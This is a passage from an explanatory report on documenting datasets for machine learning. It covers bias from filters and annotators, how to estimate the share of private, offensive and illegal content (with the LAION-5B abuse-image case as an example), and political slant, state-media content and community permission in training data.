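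A lack of familiar examples cannot be the whole cause. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators with requests in several dialects and with requests containing random typing errors that altered the text by a similar amount. Some dialects changed the filters' results substantially, but the typing errors hardly did, and neither did Indian English, which also departs from the American standard. The filters seem to react to features of particular dialects more than to unfamiliar writing in general.

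### What a word list removed from C4

C4 is a collection of 365 million English web documents that developers have used to train language models. Its creators started from an April 2019 snapshot of the web and, among other cleaning steps, deleted every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, recreated the collection without this step, recovering the roughly 30 million documents it had removed.

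Only 31% of a random sample of these documents fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Dodge and colleagues then applied the dialect program that Sap's team had used. By its estimates, the list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Inspecting the finished C4 would not have revealed this, so the team advises creators to document what they exclude as well as what they keep.

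The text that remained also contained a stereotyped association. Of the clearly positive or negative words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The "Arab" paragraphs contained 1.2 million such words, so the lower figure was not due to a lack of data. When a question-answering model built on C4 had to choose whether an Arab or a Jewish person was the bad driver, it tended to pick the Arab person. Dodge and colleagues did not show that the text caused this tendency, but they found that the gap in positive words varied by source. It was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles.

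Later work casts doubt on the dialect percentages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to judge 1,054 texts from C4 that the same program had assigned to the dialect. Among texts that the program gave a probability of at least 90%, the speakers found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% is therefore a removal rate for documents that the program labelled as being in the dialect, many of which were not. Its developers trained it on tweets, so it may be more accurate on Sap's data than on web pages. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), an earlier survey of the field, recommended human judgements of dialect over such estimates.

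The direction of the bias looks more certain than its size. Deas and colleagues found that the word list reduced the number of documents classified as African American English by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. Of the 16 newer filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the mainstream variety.

For other groups, the direction of the bias depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web text that named real people. C4's word list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. A filter that kept text resembling pages popular on Reddit removed more of the sentences naming Western men (44.6%) than Western women (33.1%). A user who reads only that developers filtered the data for safety cannot tell whom the filter removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite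 the report on Google's Gemma model as an example, because it mentions only "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content".

### Three datasets for research on fairness

Researchers have used flawed data to test many methods for making models fairer. Fabris and colleagues found that this research most often used three datasets: Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. They wrote a datasheet for each dataset, years after its publication, and found a different mixture of faults in each.

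COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The COMPAS dataset covers defendants the program scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Researchers use the data to predict who will reoffend, but the data show only who was arrested again, which depends partly on where the police look.

If 40% of released defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and the police catch half of them in one and a quarter in the other, the records will show reoffending rates of 20% and 10%. A model that reproduces the records perfectly will rate people from the more heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as risky, and testing it against the same records will not reveal the error. Fabris and colleagues warn that a method may be fair according to the arrest data but not in reality.

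German Credit has a selection bias because it covers only people to whom a bank in southern Germany granted loans between 1973 and 1975. It contains no evidence on how rejected applicants would have repaid. Its original documentation also reversed a code, which made it appear that fewer than 5% of the borrowers were German. The sex of many borrowers cannot be recovered because a single code covers both unmarried men and some groups of women.

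Adult comes closest to an accurate record, because trained interviewers collected the answers from a sample designed to represent the US population. If women earned less than men in 1994, a model that predicts income from these data should reproduce the difference. Reproducing it would be a serious flaw in software that sets salaries. Adult also has measurement problems. People tend to understate their income in surveys, and the standard task, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, uses an arbitrary threshold that strongly affects how fair a model appears.

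Despite these faults, studies still commonly rely on all three datasets, as Simson and colleagues reported in 2025. They also tested seven methods for reducing unfairness on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive trait, training 5,440 models. The ranking of the methods changed from one combination to another, and none was consistently best. Evidence that a method works on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that it will work on bank loans, and a creator who writes that a dataset is suitable for "fairness research" has said little about the tasks affected.

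### Describing the annotators and their instructions

Label bias usually begins with the people who label the data and the instructions they receive. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, drew up questions for creators about both. For the Kenyan comments, the main answers would cover:

- People: how the creators recruited the twelve annotators, where they live, their first languages, and whether the creators sought or screened out any points of view.
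- Instructions: the full text, including the definition of "abusive", who wrote it, and whether anyone tried it out first.
- Conditions: the hourly pay, any warning about upsetting content, and how annotators could ask questions.
- Labels: how many people judged each comment, how often they agreed in each language, and how the creators turned several judgements into one label.

Expertise does not always take the form that creators expect. Díaz and colleagues cite a study of tweets by young people involved with Chicago gangs, in which residents with ties to the community labelled images very differently from trained graduate students in social work. In another study, medical experts were more likely than lay people to say that a text stated a link between two medical terms when it did not, because they already knew the link was real.

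Creators may also bias a dataset deliberately. Díaz and colleagues illustrate their questions with an invented dataset of 20,000 tweets, whose creators choose annotators who have experienced online harassment in order to give more weight to the people most vulnerable to toxic language. The creators state that these annotators may be more likely to call a tweet toxic. A user who wants an average reader's judgement then knows to look for another dataset, or at least knows the direction of the bias.

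The rule for combining judgements can hide a disagreement completely. Suppose three annotators read each Kenyan comment, and only one of them knows a certain slang word. If the other two mistake it for abuse, the majority vote labels the comment "abusive", and the published file omits the vote of the annotator who understood it. Publishing all three votes would let users find the disputed comments. But with only twelve annotators, a table linking each person's votes to an age, home town and first language could identify them to anyone angry about how they judged political speech. The creators can publish the votes under random codes and give personal details only as totals.

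### Biases that nobody has looked for

Creators cannot list biases they have not looked for, and they cannot look for everything. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) notes that many datasets are far too large for anyone to check by hand. Outsiders often find the faults later. Sap and colleagues studied tweet datasets that other teams had published one and two years earlier, and the corrected version of German Credit appeared in 2019, 25 years after the original.

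But creators do know which checks they made, so they can list them, including those that found nothing, and name the obvious ones they skipped. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) similarly asks researchers to define the type of bias they focused on and explain how it relates to other types. For the Kenyan comments, the creators might state that they compared false accusations between languages, but not between men and women or between regions.

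A finding of no bias means little unless the sample size is reported. If the second panel had supplied 40 harmless comments per language instead of 400, the same rates would have meant six mislabelled Swahili comments and two English ones. The margin of error would have been about 13 points, too wide to establish a gap of 10. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that audits which ignore this uncertainty raise false alarms and miss real bias. Checking many groups also produces false alarms, because about one in 20 comparisons at the usual 95% level will look significant by chance even if no bias exists. Creators should therefore report how many comparisons they made, not only the striking ones.

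They can also make it easy for others to add to the list. Dodge and colleagues examined only some of the possible problems in C4 themselves, and opened a public page for discussing its faults.

### Bias and power

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, object to the idea of bias itself. Their main example is Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015 the company cancelled the accounts of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans because its software failed to recognise their names as real. Anyone who calls this a bias in the training data will want to add more Indigenous names. Miceli and colleagues accept that diagnosis but think it draws attention away from who decides what a real name is, and whether Facebook needs such a policy at all.

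They argue that defining bias as a distortion presupposes an undistorted truth. In their view, questions such as what counts as a real name or an offensive remark have no neutral answer, only the answer of whoever had the authority to choose the categories. "Debiasing" the data then means applying that person's decision more accurately. They add that researchers too readily blame annotators, who are often poorly paid and must apply categories set by managers and clients.

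The criticism applies to the sample disclosure above, which mentions ten annotators from Nairobi but leaves out the people who hired them, defined "abusive" and decided that nobody from the coast needed to take part. The "source" of a bias should include such decisions. The disclosure does at least identify whose judgement served as the standard, so readers can dispute it. Miceli and colleagues want documentation to also cover the working conditions and organisations that shaped the data.

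Measuring bias can also help people with little power. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, workers labeled text differently when they were told different things. That result shifts some of the responsibility from the workers to the people who designed the task, and it gives speakers of the dialect a specific complaint. A company could more easily dismiss that complaint as anecdotal without the numbers.

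Still, a bias statement cannot settle whether a system should exist. Miceli and colleagues point out that accurate facial recognition is dangerous when used by an oppressive government. The creators of a face dataset could truthfully report equal error rates for every group, and a government could use software trained on it to track people in every group.

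## Private, offensive and illegal content

A dataset can be free of measurable bias and still contain material that harms people. Documentation forms often put all such material under one heading, such as "sensitive content", although it poses three separate problems:

- Private data reveal protected or confidential facts about a person, such as an illness or a home address.
- Offensive content insults, frightens or distresses people who see it.
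- Illegal content is material that people may not lawfully possess.

### Why one box is not enough

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. These are data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The question on sensitive data in Gebru and colleagues' datasheet also lists locations, finances, government identity numbers and criminal history. The Kenyan comments reveal political opinions, and deleting the usernames would not fully protect the writers, because anyone could paste a comment into a search engine and might find the original page.

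Material can be private without looking sensitive. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that researchers have used for over a decade. Its swimwear categories included photographs of people on beaches who had not consented to them. Using a commercial face-search service, they easily matched some of the pictures to real people, most of them women, including teachers and medical professionals. They also point out that a Creative Commons licence on a photograph settles only the copyright, not whether the person pictured consented.

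A medical record, a slur and an unlawful image therefore need different treatment:

| | Medical record of a named person | Slur in a comment | Image of child sexual abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Exposes the patient | Distresses readers, and a model may learn to repeat it | Abuses the child again each time someone shares it, and puts the holder in breach of the law |
| What creators should do | Remove the identifying details, or obtain consent and restrict access | Keep it if the task needs it, and label it | Report it to the police or a child-protection hotline, and remove it without copying or circulating it |
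| What to write | Which facts the records contain, whether anyone could identify the patients, and on what basis the creators hold the data | Which groups the slurs target, how common they are and how to filter them out | Which checks the creators ran, when, and how many items they removed, but never where the items were |

A creator who ticks a box marked "contains sensitive content" has told the user none of this. The box might even do harm if users take it to mean that a warning is enough. A warning can prepare readers for a slur, but it doesn't make it lawful to hold child abuse images, which are illegal in the United States and most other jurisdictions, as Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) notes.

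An item can fall into more than one of these categories. A comment that insults a woman by name and reveals that she is ill is both offensive and private. Images of abuse are private data as well as illegal content. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the non-profit LAION (2023) stated that the GDPR required such images to be deleted immediately.

### Estimating how much there is

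A company that plans to show the Kenyan comments to newly hired moderators will want to know whether slurs appear in one comment in ten or one in a thousand. Reading all 20,000 comments would take weeks, so the creators might search for slurs with a program. Suppose the program flags 1,600 comments, or 8%.

The program will miss some slurs and flag some harmless comments. To find out how often, the creators ask people to read a random selection of comments and compare their judgements with the program's. Two figures matter. Sensitivity is the share of comments with slurs that the program flags, here 0.80. Specificity is the share of comments without slurs that it correctly leaves alone, here 0.97. The creators can then correct the flagged rate:

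true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 6.5%

About 1,300 comments contain slurs. As a check, the program catches 80% of these, or 1,040, and wrongly flags 3% of the other 18,700, or about 560, for a total of about 1,600 flagged comments.

The total is not far from the raw count, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. The list of flagged comments is much less reliable. Deleting all 1,600 would remove about 560 comments without slurs and leave about 260 with slurs in the file.

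When the material is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the program had flagged 3.5% of the comments, the formula would give a true rate of about 0.6%. But if the specificity were 0.965 instead of 0.97, false alarms alone would account for all the flags and the estimate would be zero. Creators should therefore check many harmless comments and treat each language separately. They should publish both error rates and the number of comments used to measure them.

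Dataset creators who search for private content and find none should still report an upper limit on how much there could be. Suppose they read 1,000 random comments, looking for private home addresses, and find none. If 0.3% of all the comments contained an address, a sample of this size would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The creators can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of the comments contain an address. In a dataset of 20,000 comments, that could still be 60 comments. When a search finds nothing, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items checked, assuming that the readers recognise every address they see.

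Researchers need a different method for illegal images, partly because they usually may not look at them. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, most American institutions cannot lawfully view such images even to verify them. Researchers instead use software that turns each image into a short code called a hash, then compare it with the hashes of images that child-protection organisations have already identified. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash can also match a resized or slightly altered copy. Neither will match an image that nobody has reported, so a search that finds nothing shows only that no image in the dataset matched a particular list on a particular date.

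### Two withdrawn datasets

LAION-5B consists of 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION published it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

The documentation for LAION-5B disclosed many of the dataset's faults. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) reported that their software had flagged 3% of the images as sexual. They tried to filter out illegal content, but tagged offensive images instead of removing them so that users could decide for themselves. They strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. The paper's appended datasheet warned of explicit, racist and abusive material, sensitive facts about people and possibly confidential data. It ruled out using the dataset for military work, surveillance or finished products, and gave an email address and a form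 for removal requests.

The datasheet was weakest on illegal material, with no direct question about whether any item is illegal to possess. The closest question was whether "export controls or other regulatory restrictions" apply to the dataset or to individual items, and LAION answered "No".

The 3% figure is also hard to interpret. The appendix gives both error rates only for an earlier detector, which caught 96% of explicit images in a test and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. A detector with that false-alarm rate would flag about 8% of a collection with no explicit images, so applying the correction formula to the 3% figure gives a negative rate, which is impossible. The test used 1,000 images from each of five categories, three of them sexual, and its error rates evidently do not apply to ordinary web images. LAION reported that the later detector was 96.1% accurate on 3,000 images,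 but accuracy alone does not separate missed images from false alarms.

In *Multimodal datasets*, outside researchers Birhane and Prabhu (2021) had already reported pornography, depictions of rape, and racist slurs in LAION-400M, the dataset's smaller predecessor. Schuhmann and colleagues improved their tagging in response to such findings.

The tags covered the images but not the captions. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. It flagged 0.30% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.34% of the LAION-5B captions. At the latter rate, about 8 million captions would be flagged in the whole English part. Some of the worst captions, including descriptions of sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures, so filtering by image alone would not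 have removed them.

The audit's margins of error were at most 0.006 percentage points, but they covered only sampling error. If the detector wrongly flagged three harmless captions in every thousand, these mistakes could account for almost all the captions it flagged. The rise in the flagged rate between the two datasets is better evidence than either rate alone, because the same detector judged both. Birhane and colleagues attribute the rise to the growth in dataset size, though they also note that LAION had loosened its rule for how well a caption must match its image.

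In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported a much graver problem, the presence of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in training data. Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, used hash matching and software that looked for similar images to find many hundreds of known abuse images, along with new candidates that outside organisations then verified. According to 404 Media, the study counted 3,226 suspected cases, 1,008 of which had been externally validated.

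LAION withdrew the dataset immediately and asked everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect material. But LAION-5B contained only links, and many users had already downloaded the images. Thiel warned, in a report quoted in DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset*, that having a copy whose images were downloaded even in late 2023 "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images". The datasheet's warnings about offensive content would not have prepared users for this.

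The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared in August 2024. To make it, LAION (2024) compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and further hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It also removed 399 links to legal pictures that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. One of the two versions omits about 65 million more suspicious entries, and the stricter one omits about 176 million, including most sexual images.

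The number of illegal images is still disputed. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) suggested that thousands more were likely, because the researchers had checked only part of the dataset. LAION replied that 2,236 was an upper limit, and probably too high, since many of the links no longer worked. That is a fair limit for material the partner organisations knew about in July 2024, but not for all illegal material, because an image that nobody had reported would not match any hash.

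Random checks could not have ruled out such links. The 2,236 links amount to about one in 2.6 million, so someone would have had to inspect nearly 8 million random images to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

In an earlier case, the offensive words were the dataset's own labels. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million very small pictures, by searching the web for nouns from WordNet, a lexical database. The nouns included racist and misogynistic slurs, which became labels for pictures of people. Prabhu and Birhane were the first to audit the dataset, in 2020. A user can filter out comments that contain slurs, but a model trained on these labels would learn the slurs as correct names for people.

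MIT withdrew the dataset permanently. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), it said the pictures were so small that people would struggle to recognise what they showed, so checking them by hand would not guarantee a clean dataset. Biometric Update reported that MIT also asked users to delete their copies. As with LAION-5B, it had no way to make them comply.

### What to disclose

For the Kenyan comments, a useful disclosure would state:

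- Kinds: ethnic slurs and threats, the political opinions of the people who wrote the comments, and any private facts about people they mention.
- Prevalence: about 6.5% of comments contain a slur, with a margin of error and a separate figure for each language.
- Detection method: the program and its version, its sensitivity and specificity, how many comments people read, and what nobody looked for.
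- Removals: what the creators deleted or masked, by what rule, and how many comments this affected in each language. The word list that cleaned C4 shows how much harmless text a careless rule can remove.
- Content warning: what a reader will see, placed where it appears before any sample.
- Access conditions: who may have the data, and what they must agree to.
- Removal contact: where to report a problem, how soon someone will reply, and how users will hear about changes.

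A warning works best when it is specific. "May contain disturbing content" could describe most text from the web. If the warning is "contains ethnic insults and threats from an election campaign", a moderator can choose not to open the file, or a manager can arrange support. Warnings can also describe how the data should be handled. LAION states that its cleaned dataset is not for casual viewing and that only trained researchers should inspect it, for scientific or safety purposes.

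Birhane and colleagues would also publish the detector's raw score for each item so users can set their own limits. A company that illustrates children's stories might exclude anything slightly doubtful, while one that produces stock photographs might accept more.

Gated access requires users to meet a condition before downloading a dataset. For Re-LAION-5B, they have to state their affiliation on Hugging Face and accept that the data may contain explicit and upsetting material. This will not stop someone who lies or who gets a copy from a colleague. A gate may be more useful as a register of users, because the creators can write to everyone on it when they discover a fault. When LAION withdrew the original dataset, it posted an appeal on its website, which users would see only if they visited the site or followed the news.

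A removal contact is useful only if someone acts on the messages. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Thiel said that the Stanford investigation began after an outsider spotted suspicious material in LAION-5B and failed to get anyone to act. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) found in *TEDI* that very few of 114 datasets containing human voices documented basic maintenance, such as a process for removing records.

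Creators should also explain what removing an item achieves. In its datasheet, LAION assured people that getting a picture deleted from the website that hosted it would automatically remove it from the dataset too. That is true for anyone who follows the link later, but not for users who have already downloaded the picture or for models trained on it.

### Could disclosure or removal do harm?

Describing harmful material can help abusers find it. Prabhu and Birhane alerted ImageNet's curators to the non-consensual photographs but refused to publish how many there were or where, for fear of drawing attention to them. Computer security has a similar problem. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes adding security questions to datasheets but concedes that public answers might help attackers.

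Users mostly need to know what kind of material a dataset contains, how much there is and how it was detected, none of which reveals where an item is. Creators can also help people clean old copies without publishing a list of the illegal links, as LAION did. Users compare their copy with the new version and delete every entry that the new version lacks. This removes tens of millions of entries, nearly all of them harmless, so the illegal links are hard to pick out.

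Labels on individual items carry more risk. Marking which Kenyan comments contain slurs does little harm, since slurs are easy to find online. But marking the comments that contain home addresses would make potential victims easy to find, so the creators should delete or mask the addresses instead of tagging them.

Telling a dataset's creators about a problem privately first gives them time to take the data down before the news draws people to it. LAION complained that it learned of the Stanford findings from the press, a day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. Someone who reports a problem and gets no response, as Thiel's informant did, has a stronger case for going public.

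The opposite worry is that creators will remove too much. Without its abusive comments, the Kenyan dataset would be useless for training moderation software. According to its datasheet, LAION similarly kept offensive samples for safety researchers and people working on better filters.

The argument is sound for offensive text if the dataset's purpose requires such text. It is weaker for a general collection that most people will use to train image generators. Its creators could offer a filtered version by default and release the offensive part separately to researchers who ask for it.

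Removing private details usually does less harm to a dataset than removing offensive content. If dataset creators replace a phone number with a placeholder, a threat in the same message is still recognizable. They need more care when masking names and references to communities. "People like you should leave" may be abusive only because of who "you" are, and a model cannot learn that if the creators have masked every reference to a group. They could mask the names of private individuals, keep those of communities and public figures, and explain the rule.

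The argument does not justify keeping illegal images. Creators can use hash lists to search for known abuse images without possessing any, and LAION recommends that anyone who builds a dataset from the web get these lists from child-protection organisations. Detecting new images is harder and may require training a detector on real ones, but only organisations with legal authority to hold such images should do that.

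## Political and cultural content

Dataset creators can check images against hash lists because child-protection organisations broadly agree on what is illegal, but people agree much less about political and cultural material. The forms compared in the first section include a privacy question about whether the data reveal anyone's political opinions. They have no direct question about which side the text favours or what a government kept out of it.

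Political content is material about government, policy, elections or disputed territory. Political slant is a surplus of material favouring one side, measured on some scale. A censored source lacks material that an authority has deleted, blocked in a review before publication or made people afraid to write. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* defines censorship more narrowly, as restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out, to distinguish it from prejudices that models pick up from ordinary text. Culturally restricted material is subject to a community's own rules, even if anyone can download it. An example is a recording of a ceremonial song that people should hear only in one season.

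Political content, slant and omission can each occur without the others. The Kenyan comments are full of politics, but they would have little slant if supporters of the two main candidates had written about equally often. An encyclopedia might contain little politics because its editors rejected every entry about a protest, and counting the remaining political articles would not reveal those rejections.

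### Measuring slant in training text

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets used to train open language models. They used two other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

In the four datasets used early in training, only 4.5% to 6.2% of documents leaned left or right, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. The two datasets used later, to turn a model into an assistant, had less political content (about 2.5%) but higher left-to-right ratios, at 6.3 to 1 and 4.5 to 1.

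These figures depend on how accurately the models sorted the documents. In a test on American news articles, the models recognised 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, so the true surplus of left-leaning documents may be larger. They also labelled 14% of neutral articles as left or right. As with LAION's detector of sexual images, the error rate on ordinary web pages must be lower than in the test, but even a small error rate matters when about 95% of documents are neutral. An independent count of articles from left- and right-leaning news outlets also found more left-leaning articles in three of the datasets.

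The "neutral" group also combines centrist political text with nonpolitical text, so a creator who reports that 95% of a dataset is neutral has not shown that its political text is balanced.

Ceron and colleagues then scored each dataset's position on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. They compared these scores with the models' responses to 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries and found an average correlation of 0.88. This is weak evidence that a model's positions came from a particular dataset, because the early-stage datasets' positions also correlated with one another, at 0.96 on average. A model would probably match a dataset it was not trained on almost as well. Ceron and colleagues state that the correlation does not establish a cause.

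### Censored and state-run sources

Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared two Chinese-language encyclopedias, Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. The Chinese government blocks Wikipedia but permits Baidu Baike, which is about 16 times larger, reviews edits before publication and accepts only government media as sources on sensitive subjects. Yang and Roberts used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and place words close together if people use them in similar contexts.

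Words for freedom and for collective action, such as protests, were closer to words for chaos and decline in the Baidu embeddings than in the Wikipedia embeddings. The effect sizes were 0.62 and 0.66, where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. Words related to the Communist Party were closer to words for stability and prosperity in the Baidu embeddings, with an effect size of 1.05.

The researchers then trained programs to classify news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines and changing only the embeddings. The most accurate program was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen little difference, but the errors differed by subject. One program using Baidu's embeddings classified a headline about Taiwan's president hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as negative,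 while human readers and the version using Wikipedia's embeddings classified it as positive. These differences between the embeddings were smaller in the most accurate program than in the simplest one, and for headlines about elections the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Yang and Roberts could not isolate the effect of censorship, because the two encyclopedias also have different writers and readers. They expected Baidu's embeddings to be more negative about dissidents, but on one of their two measures the result pointed the other way. This is probably because Baidu Baike had so little text about these people, and a slant score cannot measure opinions in articles that nobody was allowed to publish. Chinese Wikipedia, though smaller, had more pages linking to 12 of the 18 people tested.

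Training datasets can also contain text that governments produced or coordinated. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, so the overall figure greatly understates the state's share of text on these subjects.

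Waight and colleagues also experimented with an open model, Llama 2, by giving it extra training on state-coordinated text. As few as 6,400 documents changed its answers. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. This experiment is much better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, although documents added at the end of training may have more influence than the same documents scattered through a huge collection. An audit covering 37 countries fits the same explanation. Where the press was less free, models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in the country's main language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports a similar pattern for a newer model, GPT-5.5.

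A share is informative only if readers know what it is a share of. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched two large web collections for articles from state media, a term that covers both independent public broadcasters and outlets under government control. In the English collection, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. But over the same period, state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of the whole collection. Controlled outlets therefore went from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%. The jump in their share of state media at the end of the period came mainly from independent publishers blocking the programs that copy web pages, which changed the political mix of the remaining pages.

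State media accounts for a far larger share of the pages in some smaller languages. It supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those came from controlled outlets. It supplied 7.0% of the Hausa pages, nearly all from independent broadcasters. Dataset creators should therefore report, for each language, the share of pages from state media and the share of those pages from controlled outlets.

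### Offensiveness in different countries

Annotators from different countries can read the same political comment differently. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English comments for offensiveness. At least three people from each of eight regions rated each of the 4,554 comments.

Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. The average spread between the regions' majority votes was 0.47 for these comments, compared with 0.41 for comments chosen because earlier annotators had probably disagreed about them. Raters in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries judged one comment about transgender athletes offensive. Those in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the two Asian regions did not, so the split was not simply between the West and everyone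 else.

However, agreement within regions was also low, ranging from 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 between regions. A rater's region therefore predicts only a little about that person's judgement, and choosing three other raters might have reversed a region's majority. All the raters were fluent in English, and the comments came from existing English datasets, which probably contain few insults specific to Kenyan politics.

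The creators of the Kenyan dataset should not present their labels as "the Kenyan view" of abuse. Davani and colleagues likewise decline to treat any region's labels as more correct than another's.

### Permission from communities

Open-data projects often follow the FAIR principles, which call for data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. These describe the data and leave out the people they came from. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 to fill that gap, as it recounts in *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025). The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* explains the first three, and ELOKA, an Arctic data service, lists the aims of the fourth:

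- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should be able to benefit from the data.
- Authority to control: others must recognise their rights in the data and respect their authority over it.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data must share how its use supports Indigenous self-determination.
- Ethics: the work should minimise harm, serve justice and take account of future uses.

A recording that anyone can find and download may satisfy the FAIR data principles but violate the CARE principles. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) explains that researchers took much Indigenous material before rules required informed consent. Publishers and archives later put it online, where programs can copy it for AI training.

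Traditional Knowledge labels let communities attach their own rules to cultural material. Local Contexts' *Traditional Knowledge Labels* describes rules for material that is sacred, restricted by gender or subject to seasonal conditions. Only the community concerned can apply a label. Researchers and institutions can instead attach a notice that recognises Indigenous interests, according to Oregon Digital's *Local Contexts*.

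The Passamaquoddy, an Indigenous people of Maine and New Brunswick, used the labels to correct a record at the US Library of Congress. The old entry listed "Passamaquoddy War Song; Trading Song" as a single title and a Harvard museum as the rights holder. According to the Sustainable Heritage Network, the entry updated after community listening sessions named two songs in the Passamaquoddy language and carried three labels, for attribution, outreach and non-commercial use.

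A program that copies only the lyrics into a training file would leave behind the labels that inform people. Dataset creators can keep each label with its item and state whom they asked for permission, who answered for the community, and on what conditions. People who reuse others' datasets may not know whom to ask. Noh's *The Data We Don't See* (2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, over 70% of which lacked critical attribution information.

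### What to disclose

For the Kenyan comments, a useful statement would cover these points:

| Topic | What the creators would state |
|---|---|
| Sources and their shares | Each website, its owner, any party or government control, and its number of comments |
| Earlier removals | Whether moderators or officials had already deleted comments, and how soon after posting the creators copied them |
| Countries and dates | Kenyan websites, January to August 2022, with counts by month; some writers may live abroad |
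| Events covered | The campaign, the vote on 9 August and the first three weeks of argument over the result, but not the Supreme Court's ruling in September |
| Slant | How many comments favour each main candidate, who judged this, by what instructions, and how often they agreed |
| Disputed names and borders | Which names the creators use in any place labels, for example for Migingo Island, which Kenya and Uganda both claim |
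| Community permission | Whether anyone looked for restricted songs or ceremonial text, and how a community can raise a concern |

How a dataset treats borders matters even when the dataset is about something else. Li and colleagues gave a language model articles to use when answering questions about territorial disputes. When the articles came from one country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims.

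Dataset creators should report annotator agreement separately for each question. In the study by Ceron and colleagues, two annotators agreed closely about whether a document supported environmental protection (0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but much less about restrictive financial policy (0.48). The average of 0.66 would have hidden how uncertain the financial labels were.

Comparing how often annotators labelled harmless comments from each candidate's supporters "abusive" can show whether they treated the supporters alike, which counting the supporters cannot. This comparison is more important for moderation software, and the creators can make it in the same way as they check the gap between languages. If annotators mislabelled one side's comments more often, the company in Mombasa could end up silencing that side at the next election.

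### Describing contested material or removing it

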